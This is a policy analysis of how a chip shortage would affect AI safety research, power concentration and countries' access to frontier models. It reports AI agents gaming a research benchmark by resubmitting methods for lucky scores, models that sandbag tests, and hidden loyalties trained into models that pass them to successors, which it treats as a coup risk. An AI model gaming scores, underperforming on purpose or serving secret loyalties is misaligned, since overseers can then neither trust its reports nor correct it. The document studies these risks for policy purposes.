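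Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so some people would welcome an end to new open-weight releases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges this risk but says that open models distribute power and reduce single points of failure. A chip shortage strengthens the case for publishing the largest models, because researchers with access to a public computing cluster could still study them, while few criminals could run them at scale.

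### Who should give up compute for safety

Safety research inside the companies also competes for chips. In the paper that supplied the equation for the pace of research, Gan asks where a developer should find the compute if a regulator wants it to do more safety research. The starting shares are again 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The 5% is an assumption, but Gan reports that Anthropic's safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026.

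If the compute comes from customers' share, new capabilities arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, each new capability arrives later. That gives safety researchers more time to learn beforehand, but the company spends longer with models that are already dangerous. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free once capability research has finished.

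Gan's answer depends mainly on how many of those freed chips customers could use. If customers could eventually use more than 63.5% of all compute, taking compute from them now reduces more risk for each unit of service they lose than taking it from capability research. If they could use less, capability research should contribute as well. Customers would be well above that threshold if they could use every freed chip, which would give them 95% of the compute, and well below it if they could never use more than their original 45%.

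In Gan's model, if customers give up 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received during the 18 months of rapid progress, safety's share of compute can rise from 5% to about 15% throughout. The modelled probability of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI, then falls from 75% to 58%. It falls to 51% if safety instead gets more than a third of the compute at the start and drops back to 5% by the halfway point. Early safety work does more good because it protects against all the danger still to come, and customers lose less because the models are weaker and the company has fewer chips. Letting the developer cut capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point.

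These percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and if the starting risk is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%. Gan also assumes that half of what safety researchers learn needs no dedicated compute, so doubling their compute speeds up their learning by only about a fifth. The 63.5% threshold is slightly more robust because it doesn't change with the starting risk, but it does change with how useful safety research is. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, customers should pay even if they could use none of the freed chips, because slowing down would mostly prolong the danger.

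The answer can change when customers are already rationed. Gan assumes diminishing returns to service, so taking away a chip hurts customers more when they have few left. If they had to give up 34.5% of their service instead of 11.5%, the threshold would rise to 106.5%. No share can exceed 100%, so taking chips from capability research would then be the smaller loss, however many chips customers could use later. The answer changes when customers' share of the compute falls to about 22%.

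Capability research also becomes the better source of compute for safety if it starts with more than 64% of the total, because losing one percentage point then slows it less. The developer that responds to a chip freeze by raising its research share to 75% and cutting its customers' share to 20% is above that threshold, so by Gan's reasoning, any further compute for safety should come from capability research. Gan suggests that this may already apply to Anthropic, because so little of its compute budget goes to paying customers. But the rest of the budget includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

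A freeze also has the opposite effect, because slowing research causes a longer delay when no new chips are coming. Gan found that changes in the growth of compute moved the threshold only slightly, but the baseline is a stock that doubles every six months, which is far from a freeze. Rationing probably matters more. The larger problem is that Gan assumes the developer obeys the regulator and has no aims of its own. A real developer that was short of chips and worried about its rivals would probably cut compute for its customers first and for its capability research last.

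### AI that does alignment research

Developers also hope that AI can do much of the alignment research, so that safety keeps up as AI speeds up the rest of their work. In April, Anthropic tried this by having nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways a weak model could train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, but their method later failed to help Claude Sonnet 4.

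In the August study by Chen and colleagues, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, received a score and tried again. Experienced human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. But the humans could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Agents also cheated in 2.4% of the sessions, for example by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

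The study also had a weaker model improve a stronger one, which is closer to what developers would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Anthropic reports that this work closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version. The scores cover only the ten faults in the study, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

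Each agent cost about $4 an hour in inference, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. The $2,400 that OpenAI's median researcher uses in a day would pay for 25 such agents working around the clock. Even if a shortage raised the price tenfold, an agent would cost about $40 an hour, still much less than a person.

The price probably wouldn't stop this research, but competition for chips might. The agents run on inference compute that a company short of chips could sell to paying customers instead. Capability researchers also want the agents. Anthropic notes that alignment research, unlike capability research, often involves "fuzzier" problems with no clear measure of success. A manager with too few chips will therefore find capability research easier to justify. Plans that rely on AI to do safety research could then lose their compute just when capability research is being automated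 fastest.

A compute shortage would affect small experiments least. At half an hour each, 150 attempts take 75 hours on one chip, which even a poor university could manage. Anthropic has published the software that runs the agents, and outsiders could try it with open-weight models in place of Claude. Experiments that check whether a method also works on a frontier model are most at risk, because they take far more compute and only the developer can run them.

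### Reserved chips, guaranteed access and the right to publish

CNAS wants Congress to give NAIRR much more money. That would help now, but in a supply shock rental prices would rise and a fixed budget would buy fewer chip hours. A government that wants research to continue through a shock should reserve chips or chip hours in advance.

Some public machines could already serve this purpose. Germany's JUPITER has 23,536 advanced Nvidia chips, enough to run hundreds of copies of Kimi K3, though far fewer than the roughly 200,000 in xAI's Colossus 1. Air Street Press tracks public and private projects, and about 80% of the newer Grace-Blackwell chips in them had only been announced by July 2026. A shock could stop those chips from ever arriving. Public computers could also partly make up for a halt in open releases. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on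 public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code. Such a model wouldn't be at the frontier, but researchers could use the data and code to study how it came to behave as it does, which they can't do with weights alone.

Public compute doesn't help anyone study a closed model, so researchers would also need guaranteed access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels of access. The highest includes white-box access, which lets evaluators examine a model's internals. White-box access has been the most useful kind for finding harmful behaviour in open models and catching those that deliberately do badly on tests, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model. The paper suggests secure computing environments and confidentiality agreements to protect the developer's secrets.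 In a shortage, a guarantee would also have to specify an amount of compute, because otherwise a developer could meet it while allowing too few queries for useful research.

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a cheaper option, which is to make developers publish small relatives of their frontier models. Researchers could run these even in a severe compute shortage. The paper argues that findings would carry over to the frontier models, partly because compressed models keep nearly all the abilities of the originals. But a compressed model can keep the original's abilities without keeping all its faults, and some faults, such as emergent misalignment, may be hard to detect in small models. The proposal would be much stronger if developers also had to test outside researchers' most important findings on their largest models and publish the results. Anthropic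 voluntarily ran such a test on its own agents' method and reported that it had failed on Sonnet 4.

Outsiders have to work inside a company to study models it hasn't released. The lead researcher of the August study came from Anthropic's Fellows programme, and the test on the unfinished Opus 4.8 would have been impossible elsewhere. Such access is still unusual even for Fellows. In April, Anthropic said that all Fellows projects used open-weight models. Air Street Press observes that the largest developers also publish less of their best work.

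A right to publish would address this if it covered failed experiments and unwelcome findings, with narrow exceptions for security and trade secrets. A company could still get around it by giving an awkward project too few chips to finish, so the right would need to come with a fixed allocation of compute.

These remedies work best together, but some can wait longer than others. A legislature can write rules on access and publication after a shock, when it will probably have fewer companies to deal with, but by then it would be too late to buy the chips for a public computer.

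## How scarce compute could concentrate power

In a long chip shortage, hospitals, newspapers, courts and armies would compete with safety researchers for the same computing power. The companies and states that still had frontier compute (the holders) would decide who got it. Concentrated power doesn't lead to disaster by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts disaster has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. One possible explanation starts with a shortage, though something could interrupt the process at each step.

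### From scarce chips to political power

At first, the shortage would leave most of the chips with the five American companies that already own them. A government could reduce this concentration by building public computing capacity before the shortage begins, or by requiring those companies to rent out some of their chips afterwards.

Those who hold scarce compute could use AI for work that used to need the consent of many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Leaders need workforces this large to cooperate, and sometimes people refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

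The agents in Anthropic's August study of automated safety research cost about $4 an hour. At that price, matching the hours that the Manhattan Project's 130,000 staff could work in a year, at 2,080 hours each, would cost about $1.1 billion. If a shortage raised the price tenfold, the cost would be about $11 billion, which Google or a large state could pay but hardly anyone else could. This compares only hours, not abilities. Most of the project's workers built and ran factories, which software agents can't do.

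Developers could train models to refuse illegal orders, and legislatures could require human staff in the posts where refusal matters most. Distrust of AI might also help. 80,000 Hours notes that people who want power may hesitate to rely on systems that could turn on them.

Customers and officials would meanwhile come to depend on the holders of compute. According to Abiri's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the US government banned Anthropic's Claude after a contract dispute, but American forces still used it during strikes on Iran in March 2026 because they could not easily remove it from their classified systems. An agency can protect itself by keeping a second supplier or running an older model on its own chips, but during a shortage the second supplier might have no capacity to spare.

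Governments could also come to depend on compute holders for money. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because citizens work and pay taxes. 80,000 Hours argues that this reason would weaken if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. Elections would still give politicians a reason to listen to voters, and the shift in revenue would probably take many years.

Finally, the holders choose whom to serve. Anthropic chose its first Glasswing partners without having to justify the choice to anyone, but a company it left out could still buy other good models. In a severe shortage, a newspaper investigating a holder might find no other seller. The holder could refuse to serve it out of a grudge and truthfully say that it had no chips to spare. A legal duty to serve customers on equal terms, like the one many countries impose on electricity companies, would make such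 a refusal harder.

A compute shortage would directly concentrate chips and give those who hold them the power to turn customers away. It would not make AI good enough to replace soldiers and officials, and would probably delay that by slowing research.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, examines the most extreme abuse of this power, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a state. Mature democracies have almost never had coups. Davidson and colleagues argue that this is because a coup requires many people to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove that requirement. They identify three main risks.

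The first is AI that is loyal to a few leaders. A president might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey the president rather than the law. Such a force might not have to be large to seize power. 80,000 Hours points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, because they persuaded other units not to intervene. A compute shortage mostly doesn't affect this risk. It might even delay it, since an AI civil service would need a great many chips. But if a war caused the shortage, armies would rush to automate and might not check whom the systems obeyed.

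An executive, an engineer or a foreign spy could give a model a hidden loyalty by training it to serve them secretly while behaving normally in tests. If that model then helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. This sabotage depends on insiders and weak security, so scarce chips don't make it easier to carry out, but they do make it harder to discover. Fewer outsiders would have a model good enough to help examine the suspect one, and a government with a single supplier couldn't compare answers from different developers. A hidden loyalty would also have wider effects if the same few models did most of the work.

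A compute shortage most clearly worsens the risk from exclusive access to advanced capability, where a few people have AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning strategy. Normally a rival catches up within months, but if only one holder could train the next model, everyone else might stay a generation behind until new chips arrived. A shortage would therefore lengthen what Gundlach and colleagues call the governance window, and small groups could use that time to gather power. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing such capabilities with several independent parties. This is possible even when very few chips are available, because the parties can share one computer.

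All of this is reasoning about what could happen. Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind or measured how capable AI would have to be for one to succeed.

### How many owners could train a frontier model

How narrow access became would depend partly on what share of the world's compute the largest training run needed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Google owned about 5 million of them, Microsoft just under 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million.

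The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It counts the companies that own enough chips for a run of a given size, first assuming all their chips are available and then assuming half are already committed to customers and other work.

| Share of world stock needed | H100-equivalents | Owners, using all their chips | Owners, using half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 million | 5 (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle) | 4 (all except Oracle) |
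| 10% | 2 million | 4 (all except Oracle) | 1 (Google) |
| 20% | 4 million | 1 (Google) | 0 |

The right-hand column is probably more realistic, at least for Google, which says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. An owner could break its contracts, and might have to in a national emergency.

Today's largest runs probably need much less than 5% of the world's stock of chips. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 equaled about 9% of all the chips sold, and only part of it trained new models. But a freeze would make runs reach these thresholds sooner. Suppose the largest run takes 1% of the world's stock and runs grow fivefold a year, as they have recently. If the stock triples every year, a run needs a little over three years to reach 5%. If the stock stops growing, the run reaches 5% after one year and would need 25% after two. Developers would presumably stop increasing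 their runs before then, but any developer that could manage one more increase would have almost no competition.

Small errors could also change the count. Oracle barely passes the 5% mark, and Epoch AI is less sure of Oracle's holdings than of the other companies' because only one research firm had published an estimate of Oracle's purchases for 2024. Chinese companies don't appear in the table individually, but together they own just over 5%, so the Chinese government could in principle combine their chips for a run of the smallest size.

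Companies can pool chips too. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Even if the largest run needed 20% of the stock, four different pairs of the companies in the table could host it without Google. Pooling is limited in practice because an owner's chips are spread across many places and chips of different designs work poorly together in a single run. Governments could also seize chips. If Washington took over all five companies' data centres in the United States, it would have more compute than any of them, and the number of owners would no longer be a good guide to who was in control.

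### One company, a few rivals or the state

The number of holders matters less than who they are and what else they control. These are the abuses that seem most likely in three possible outcomes, and the checks that would remain:

| Outcome | Likely abuses | Remaining checks |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant company | High prices, refusal to serve critics and competitors, advice slanted towards the company's interests | Courts, regulators and police; staff who refuse or speak out |
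| A few rival companies | Secret agreements on prices or customers, joint lobbying, neglect of safety to keep up | The same, plus customers who can switch and rivals who expose each other |
| State control | Surveillance, denial of service to opponents, security forces loyal to one leader | Elections, courts, the legislature and the press, where these are independent |

A dominant company would find it hard to defy a functioning state, as the June directive against Fable 5 showed. The company's influence would more likely be indirect. If legislators and journalists all asked the same company's model for advice, a slight bias in its answers could affect what they believed about the company. 80,000 Hours notes that training might introduce such a bias by accident.

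A state with its own frontier compute is more dangerous than a company in one respect, since it also has police, prisons and an army. State control also removes a check that existed in 2026, a company's ability to refuse government demands. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. The department later demanded the use of Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had publicly received before.

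Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to consider it a national-security risk to keep building Claude into its systems (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The ruling supported restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

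The courts only partly limited the government, and the first ruling came almost six months after the designation. Anthropic could afford to wait because the contract was worth less than 1% of its annualized revenue, which had reached $30 billion by the end of March. In a shortage, a government that allocated chips could punish a company far more severely by cutting its supply, and could blame the shortage for the cut.

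Company and state control can also merge. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, the US government puts all frontier AI under a council of officials and executives. The leading company holds only three of the nine seats, but it supplies the AI that advises the council, and it gradually gets its way. Formally transferring control to the state would not prevent this if officials couldn't check the AI's advice.

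Having a few rival companies looks like the least bad of the three outcomes, because a customer or agency that one company refuses can turn to another. That advantage disappears if the other companies have no spare capacity, which a supply shock makes likely.

### The case for fewer holders

Some people would still prefer very few organisations to have frontier AI. If only one organisation had AI that could help design a bioweapon, far fewer people could misuse it. A sole developer would also have less reason to cut corners on safety, because it would have no rival to race against. And when something went wrong, investigators would know who was responsible.

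There is a strong argument that having fewer holders of frontier AI reduces the risk of misuse. Some failures at a single holder could harm everyone, such as the theft of a model that helps to make a bioweapon. Suppose each holder has an independent 2% chance of such a failure each year (an invented figure). The yearly chance of at least one failure is then 18% with ten holders (1 − 0.98^10), 6% with three and 2% with one.

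The result is the reverse for a failure that only stops a holder's service. With one holder, there is a 2% chance each year that everyone loses frontier AI at once. With three, the chance that all fail in the same year is 0.02^3, or eight in a million. The real chance would be higher, because the holders use similar methods and the same suppliers. But a flawed update or hidden loyalty at a sole holder would reach every hospital and ministry that relied on it.

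The argument that concentrating compute would reduce racing assumes a single holder. A shock would probably leave several, and even a few rivals can race very hard. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone when only a handful of companies were at the frontier. 80,000 Hours adds that the race could get worse as a monopoly gets closer, because companies and states take greater risks when the loser might end up with nothing.

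Clear responsibility is useful only if someone can act on it, and a government could hardly shut down the only organization with frontier AI if it relied on that organization for its own work.

80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear whether concentrated power would raise or lower the other risks from AI. The best argument for having fewer organisations control frontier AI is about a few dangerous capabilities, mainly in biology and hacking. A society can restrict those capabilities without letting the same few organisations decide who may use AI to write a speech, run a business or investigate a minister.

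### Safeguards that don't need wide access

Some safeguards would only shift power from some people to others. Closer government oversight makes it harder for executives to abuse their position but may make it easier for officials to abuse theirs, as 80,000 Hours warns. The most useful rules would therefore constrain both executives and officials.

If compute is rationed, a legislature could reserve a share for hospitals, courts and election authorities, and require compute holders to publish their reasons for refusing a customer. This would make it harder to pass off a political refusal as a shortage. American presidents have long used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put defence orders ahead of others, but the act leaves much to the president's judgement. A better law would set the priorities itself and let emergency exceptions expire after a few months unless the legislature renewed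 them. A government could still ignore the law, but it would have to do so openly.

The law could require several parties to approve the most sensitive uses, such as removing a model's safeguards or retraining a model that the army relies on. Suppose that three of five approvers must agree and that each has a 10% chance of being corrupt. If the approvers are independent, the chance that at least three are corrupt is under 1%. If one leader appoints all five, that chance may be no better than the 10% for a single approver. How the approvers are appointed therefore matters more than how many there are. The rule also needs technical enforcement, because data centre staff could bypass a committee that only signs forms. One solution is to encrypt the model's weights and divide the key among the approvers.

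Developers can also publish rules for how their models behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic instructs the model not to help anyone gain power illegitimately, and makes no exception for itself. Such a rule could partly replace the check that soldiers could once provide by refusing orders. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has confirmed that models for the military might not be trained on it. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the limits on surveillance and weapons came from the contract. Abiri concludes that even a principled company document can't restrain a state.

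Abiri also objects to a company writing such rules alone. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a model. Their principles overlapped with Anthropic's own rules by only about half, and a model trained on them showed less bias and performed equally well. The public could therefore help write the rules even for a model it couldn't use. If the model had few users, though, inspectors would have to check whether it followed the rules. These rules do the most good if the law extends them to military and internal models, where a breach would matter most.

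Guaranteed access for courts, legislatures and opposition parties is probably the cheapest safeguard. They need good AI to examine a government's claims, draft alternatives and notice when advice from those who control frontier AI is slanted. Giving each of the 535 members of the US Congress $2,400 of AI a day, as much as OpenAI's median researcher uses, would cost about $320 million for a year of 250 working days, or 0.6% of what OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026. Opposition parties would also need a copy of the model on a computer controlled by an independent body, because they couldn't safely plan a campaign on a service whose owner or government might read their questions. The law would also have to define which parties qualify, perhaps by their share of the vote, as many countries do for public campaign money.

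Competition law is less promising, at least against a compute holder that refuses to serve someone. American courts rarely force a company to deal with its rivals, and cases are slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a judge ordered remedies only in September 2025. A chip shortage could begin and end in that time. Merger control suits a shortage better, because a regulator can block a purchase before it happens. If Microsoft bought Amazon's AI chips, for example, it would own about 30% of the world's stock, more than Google does. But a regulator would also have to watch long leases, since a company that rents another's chips for ten years controls them almost as fully as an owner would.

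## How countries without frontier compute could secure a share

A law that reserves compute for courts and opposition parties works only if the owners of the compute have to obey it. Most countries have no authority over any owner of frontier compute. In a shortage, their banks, hospitals and armies would depend on foreign companies and the governments that regulate those companies. These countries can offer money, land and electricity, and a few make something that chip factories can't do without. They could get more compute in exchange for most of these assets before a shortage than after it starts.

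### Why money buys less in a shortage

Unlike a software company, an AI developer without spare chips can serve a new customer only by giving someone else less. Suppose it can supply 100 units of service and customers already want 150 at $1 each. A country that offers $10 for ten units adds nothing to the developer's income, because it must turn away $10 of other business to serve them. The country has leverage only to the extent that it will pay more than the next buyer. Leicht thinks a large market still gives a country some leverage, since a developer may want customers there once it has more capacity, but much less leverage than it gave with ordinary software.

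Buyers may have a stronger position than this while data centre construction continues. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months on general sale, and that investors are paying for huge data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell AI to the whole world. A supply shock would weaken buyers' position by halting most construction, because a developer that can't get chips for a new data centre doesn't need foreign customers to justify building one.

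Domestic buyers might also get legal priority. The GAIN proposal in the US Congress would have given Americans a right of first refusal on American chips, and Leicht suggests that American firms may one day get the same priority for AI services. Such a rule would have little effect on foreign customers in normal times. But in the example above, if Americans wanted 110 of the 150 units demanded, they would take all 100 available, and foreign customers would get nothing at any price.

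CNAS also sees chip allocation as zero-sum, but it wants the United States to keep exporting chips to allies while refusing them to China. It argues that American AI companies need more data centre capacity than they can get at home, and that allies can provide it. Countries without frontier compute have based their most promising offer on this need.

### How often Europe has gone without

So far, rich countries without a leading developer have had nearly the same access as the United States. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States, or not at all, and 7% did so in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

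The delays hardly affected the best models. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it held that rank, but European developers could use the model through its API as soon as Americans could.

GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. Companies were unsure whether they could train on personal data, and models that handle images, audio or video faced more trouble than those that handle only text. GovAI relied on public sources and calls these attributions tentative. Companies may also prefer to blame regulators when a product isn't ready. Nine cases had another main cause, such as a lack of compute or poor support for a language. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays,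 though the act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study.

*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, wants policymakers to take such delays into account when they write rules for AI. Europe could have prevented many of its past delays by changing or clarifying its own law, but it has much less influence over newer limits on access. No publicly released model came late to the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026, but developers released several others only to selected organisations, and GovAI now thinks that American security concerns may be the greater barrier. Singapore's government has reached a similar view. ORF Middle East reports that a minister told parliament in May not to assume that the country would always get early access.

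### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht's main proposal is that US allies offer data centres in return for guaranteed access. The host provides a site, quick permits and cheap or reserved electricity. The developer or cloud company pays for the building and chips, and promises in writing to offer the same models in the host's market as in the American market. If the company breaks its promise, the host cuts off the power and the company loses the use of what it built. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a large data centre usually takes 18 to 24 months, so a country that could have a gigawatt running in one to two years would have a good basis for a deal.

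Leicht would rather countries sign deals with companies than with the US government, which tends to bring unrelated disputes into negotiations. The UK, for example, signed a technology agreement with Washington that included data centres. In December 2025, American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks, and OpenAI later backed out of its part, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

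The promise will hold only if breaking it costs the supplier more than it would gain by selling the same compute elsewhere. Suppose, using invented figures, that a site has 100,000 chips, the host's users have a claim on a fifth of them at $2 per chip-hour, and the contract sets a $1 billion penalty. While the market price is also $2, the supplier gains nothing by cheating. If the price jumps to $10, the supplier could earn another $8 an hour on each of 20,000 chips, or about $1.4 billion a year, which would cover the penalty within nine months.

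The threat to cut off power works better because a shortage also makes the chips more valuable. At $10 an hour, all 100,000 chips would bring in about $8.8 billion a year, six times what the supplier could gain by cheating. The supplier could avoid the threat by moving the chips. If the move kept them idle for three months, the supplier would lose about $2.2 billion once and then gain $1.4 billion a year from cheating, so cheating would pay off if the shortage lasted another 19 months after the move.

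The supplier would normally struggle to find another site with enough power. After a chip supply shock it would be easy, because companies would have data centres half empty for lack of chips. Buildings and electricity would then be worth much less, and a country that had not yet signed a deal would have little left to offer. A country that already hosted the chips could protect itself if it had bought some of them, or if the contract and customs law stopped them from leaving.

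A US government order could override even a well-designed contract. Contracts usually excuse a company from doing what the law forbids, so the supplier would owe no penalty, and cutting off its electricity would punish it for something it couldn't avoid. Leicht answers that companies with billions invested in allied data centres would lobby Washington for exemptions. The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that lobbying might have little effect in a crisis. Reed cited a Wired report that the June directive against Fable 5 was partly a response to Anthropic's decision to give a South Korean company, SK Telecom, access to Mythos.

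Leicht replied that the directive had not broken the principle of equal access, since Fable 5 was unavailable to Americans too. But the letter barred only foreigners, which an equal-access clause is supposed to prevent. Leicht also says that these deals mainly protect ordinary commercial access. To get restricted models such as Mythos, a country would also need to meet shared security standards, probably set by the United States.

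A supplier can promise to fight an order to cut off service in court. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Microsoft made such a promise to its European customers. That might deter a government with a weak legal case, but a hospital that lost its AI service overnight couldn't wait even a few weeks for a ruling.

### What the UAE's deal guarantees

The best-known exchange is with the United Arab Emirates. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (May 2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. G42, a state-backed AI company, is building the first gigawatt, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, the UAE got a quota of 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. Middle East AI News'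 *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* reports that the quota runs up to 2027 and could be extended to 2030.

In return, the UAE would fund AI infrastructure in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own, according to David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser (IEEE ComSoc, *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, 2025).

In return, the UAE doesn't appear to have any guarantee of access to frontier models. The partners announced nationwide access to ChatGPT, according to EnterpriseAM, but OpenAI decides which models ChatGPT offers and how much each user gets. Leicht said in June 2026 that no deal so far had included guaranteed equal access, and that the UAE was in no position to ask for it because it had struggled to get permission for the chips at all. A project in Norway, which Microsoft took over after OpenAI partly withdrew, has no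 such guarantee either.

Even the supply of chips was uncertain. Two months after the announcement, the Commerce Department no longer planned to approve any for G42, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by IEEE ComSoc. It approved a limited number in November 2025. In July 2026, the United States moved the UAE into a more trusted category for export controls, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. G42 can now buy advanced chips without limit, but it must become an American company within nine months, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026). The chips would then be in Abu Dhabi but belong to a company under US authority.

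Hosting data centres can also make a country a target. The UAE is replacing its single AI campus with smaller, hardened sites after Iran named the campus as a target, according to a Reuters report relayed in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026).

The UAE may also gain influence as an investor. In November, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A developer might hesitate to deny access to a large shareholder, though no shareholder can cancel a US government order.

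### Owning, pooling and building

A country could instead buy chips and run open-weight models on them. With 10,000 Nvidia H200s, it could run between 500 and 1,000 copies of Kimi K3, depending on how far it compressed the weights. No foreign company could switch these copies off, and they would cover much of what a ministry or hospital needs. But a bank relying on them would be less safe if its attackers had newer models. ORF Middle East adds that downloading a model replaces one dependency with another, because the user can't see the training data or rule out a hidden backdoor. It also expects US agencies to scrutinise companies that rely on Chinese models.

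Allies could pool their money to build their own frontier model. Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, for a group that might include European countries, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. At $125 billion a year, that is less than a fifth of what the five largest American cloud and AI companies planned to invest in 2026. But each six months of delay would add about $100 billion, according to Tom Reed's summary of the interview. The project would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, six times the UAE's reported yearly quota, and probably American coding agents to get started. The United States could refuse to supply either, or retaliate in trade or intelligence sharing. Leicht doubts any finance ministry would currently pay its share.

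An unfinished project could still be useful in a shock. A Blackwell chip's rated speed is a little over twice an H100's, so an alliance that had bought only a third of its planned chips would own about as much compute as Meta did at the end of 2025. If the alliance had no frontier model, it could offer compute in exchange for one.

The allies would save little money by independently building models a few months behind the frontier and publishing the weights, because a slightly worse model costs nearly as much to build as the best one. Copying the leading models is cheaper, but it works only while outsiders can use them. Leicht thinks Washington would object to the allies publishing near-frontier weights, since every dangerous capability would reach criminals within months and American developers would lose sales.

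Keeping the skills to build models costs far less. RUSI lists regional models such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, and a "fully sovereign" frontier model announced by a British industrial group. Few of these projects will reach the frontier, but they train people who can adapt a downloaded model, improve it through post-training and run it on whatever chips are available. Those people would be hard to find after a shock, when every country would want them. However, they might leave for better-paid jobs at American companies.

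### Withholding what chip factories need

Some countries without frontier compute control something that chipmakers need. The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea has two of the three main memory makers. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make about half of the silicon wafers for advanced electronics, according to *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* (Australian Institute of International Affairs). These countries could tell the United States that they will keep supplying these goods as long as their own users keep access to frontier AI.

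An American order can stop an AI service overnight, but losing access to Dutch EUV machines might not affect the United States for years. Reducing supplies of wafers or memory would work faster, but it would also leave fewer chips for everyone, including the country making the threat. The United States could also retaliate, since ASML's EUV machines depend on a light source made in San Diego.

These suppliers would have the most leverage after a disaster that destroyed factories in Taiwan. Every country trying to rebuild would want the same machines and materials, and the Netherlands or Japan could ask for a share of the new chips in return. Leicht sees such bottlenecks as a lasting asset that makes dependence at least partly mutual. According to Reed's summary, the United States would still have more leverage and a reason to build its own substitutes.

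### Pax Silica

The United States has invited many of these suppliers to join Pax Silica, an arrangement covering minerals, energy, chips, data centres and AI models. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The EU joined in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

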